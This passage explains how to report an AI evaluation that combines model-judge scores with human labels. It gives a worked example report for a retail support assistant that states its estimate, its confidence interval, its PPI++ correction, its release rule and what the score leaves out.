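A figure like "77 percent correct" tells a reader very little without the way the team got it. Arawjo gives a checklist for studies that combine human and model labels. It covers the judge's exact version and instruction, how the team drew the sample, who labelled it and how well they agreed, how well the judge matched them, and the correction with its interval and effective sample size. A release decision also needs the rule, the source of the requests, the number of versions the team tried against the same judge, and what the score leaves out. For the retailer, with some details invented, the report could read:

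> We estimate that version 14 of the support assistant answers 77.2 percent of customers' requests correctly (95 percent interval: 70.0 to 84.4). Our rule, set before testing, requires the lower end to be above 75, so this version doesn't qualify for full release. We ran it on 10,000 real requests from October and gave the model judge each question, reply and correct help page. We attach the judge's model snapshot, settings and instruction. It passed 86 percent of the replies that staff did not label. Two returns specialists labelled 100 random replies without seeing the judge's verdicts and skipped none. Both labelled the same 50, agreed on 45 and settled the other five by discussion. We used none of the 100 to write the judge's instruction. The judge passed 72 of the 76 good replies and 12 of the 24 bad ones (squared correlation with the human labels, ρ² = 0.27). We corrected its score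 with PPI++, which makes the estimate as precise as one from 137 human labels. We compared 14 versions with the judge and chose version 14 before drawing the 100 replies. The score doesn't cover tone, failed requests or policies introduced since October. Staff will label 1,000 live replies during a four-week release to 5 percent of customers, and we will then apply the same rule.
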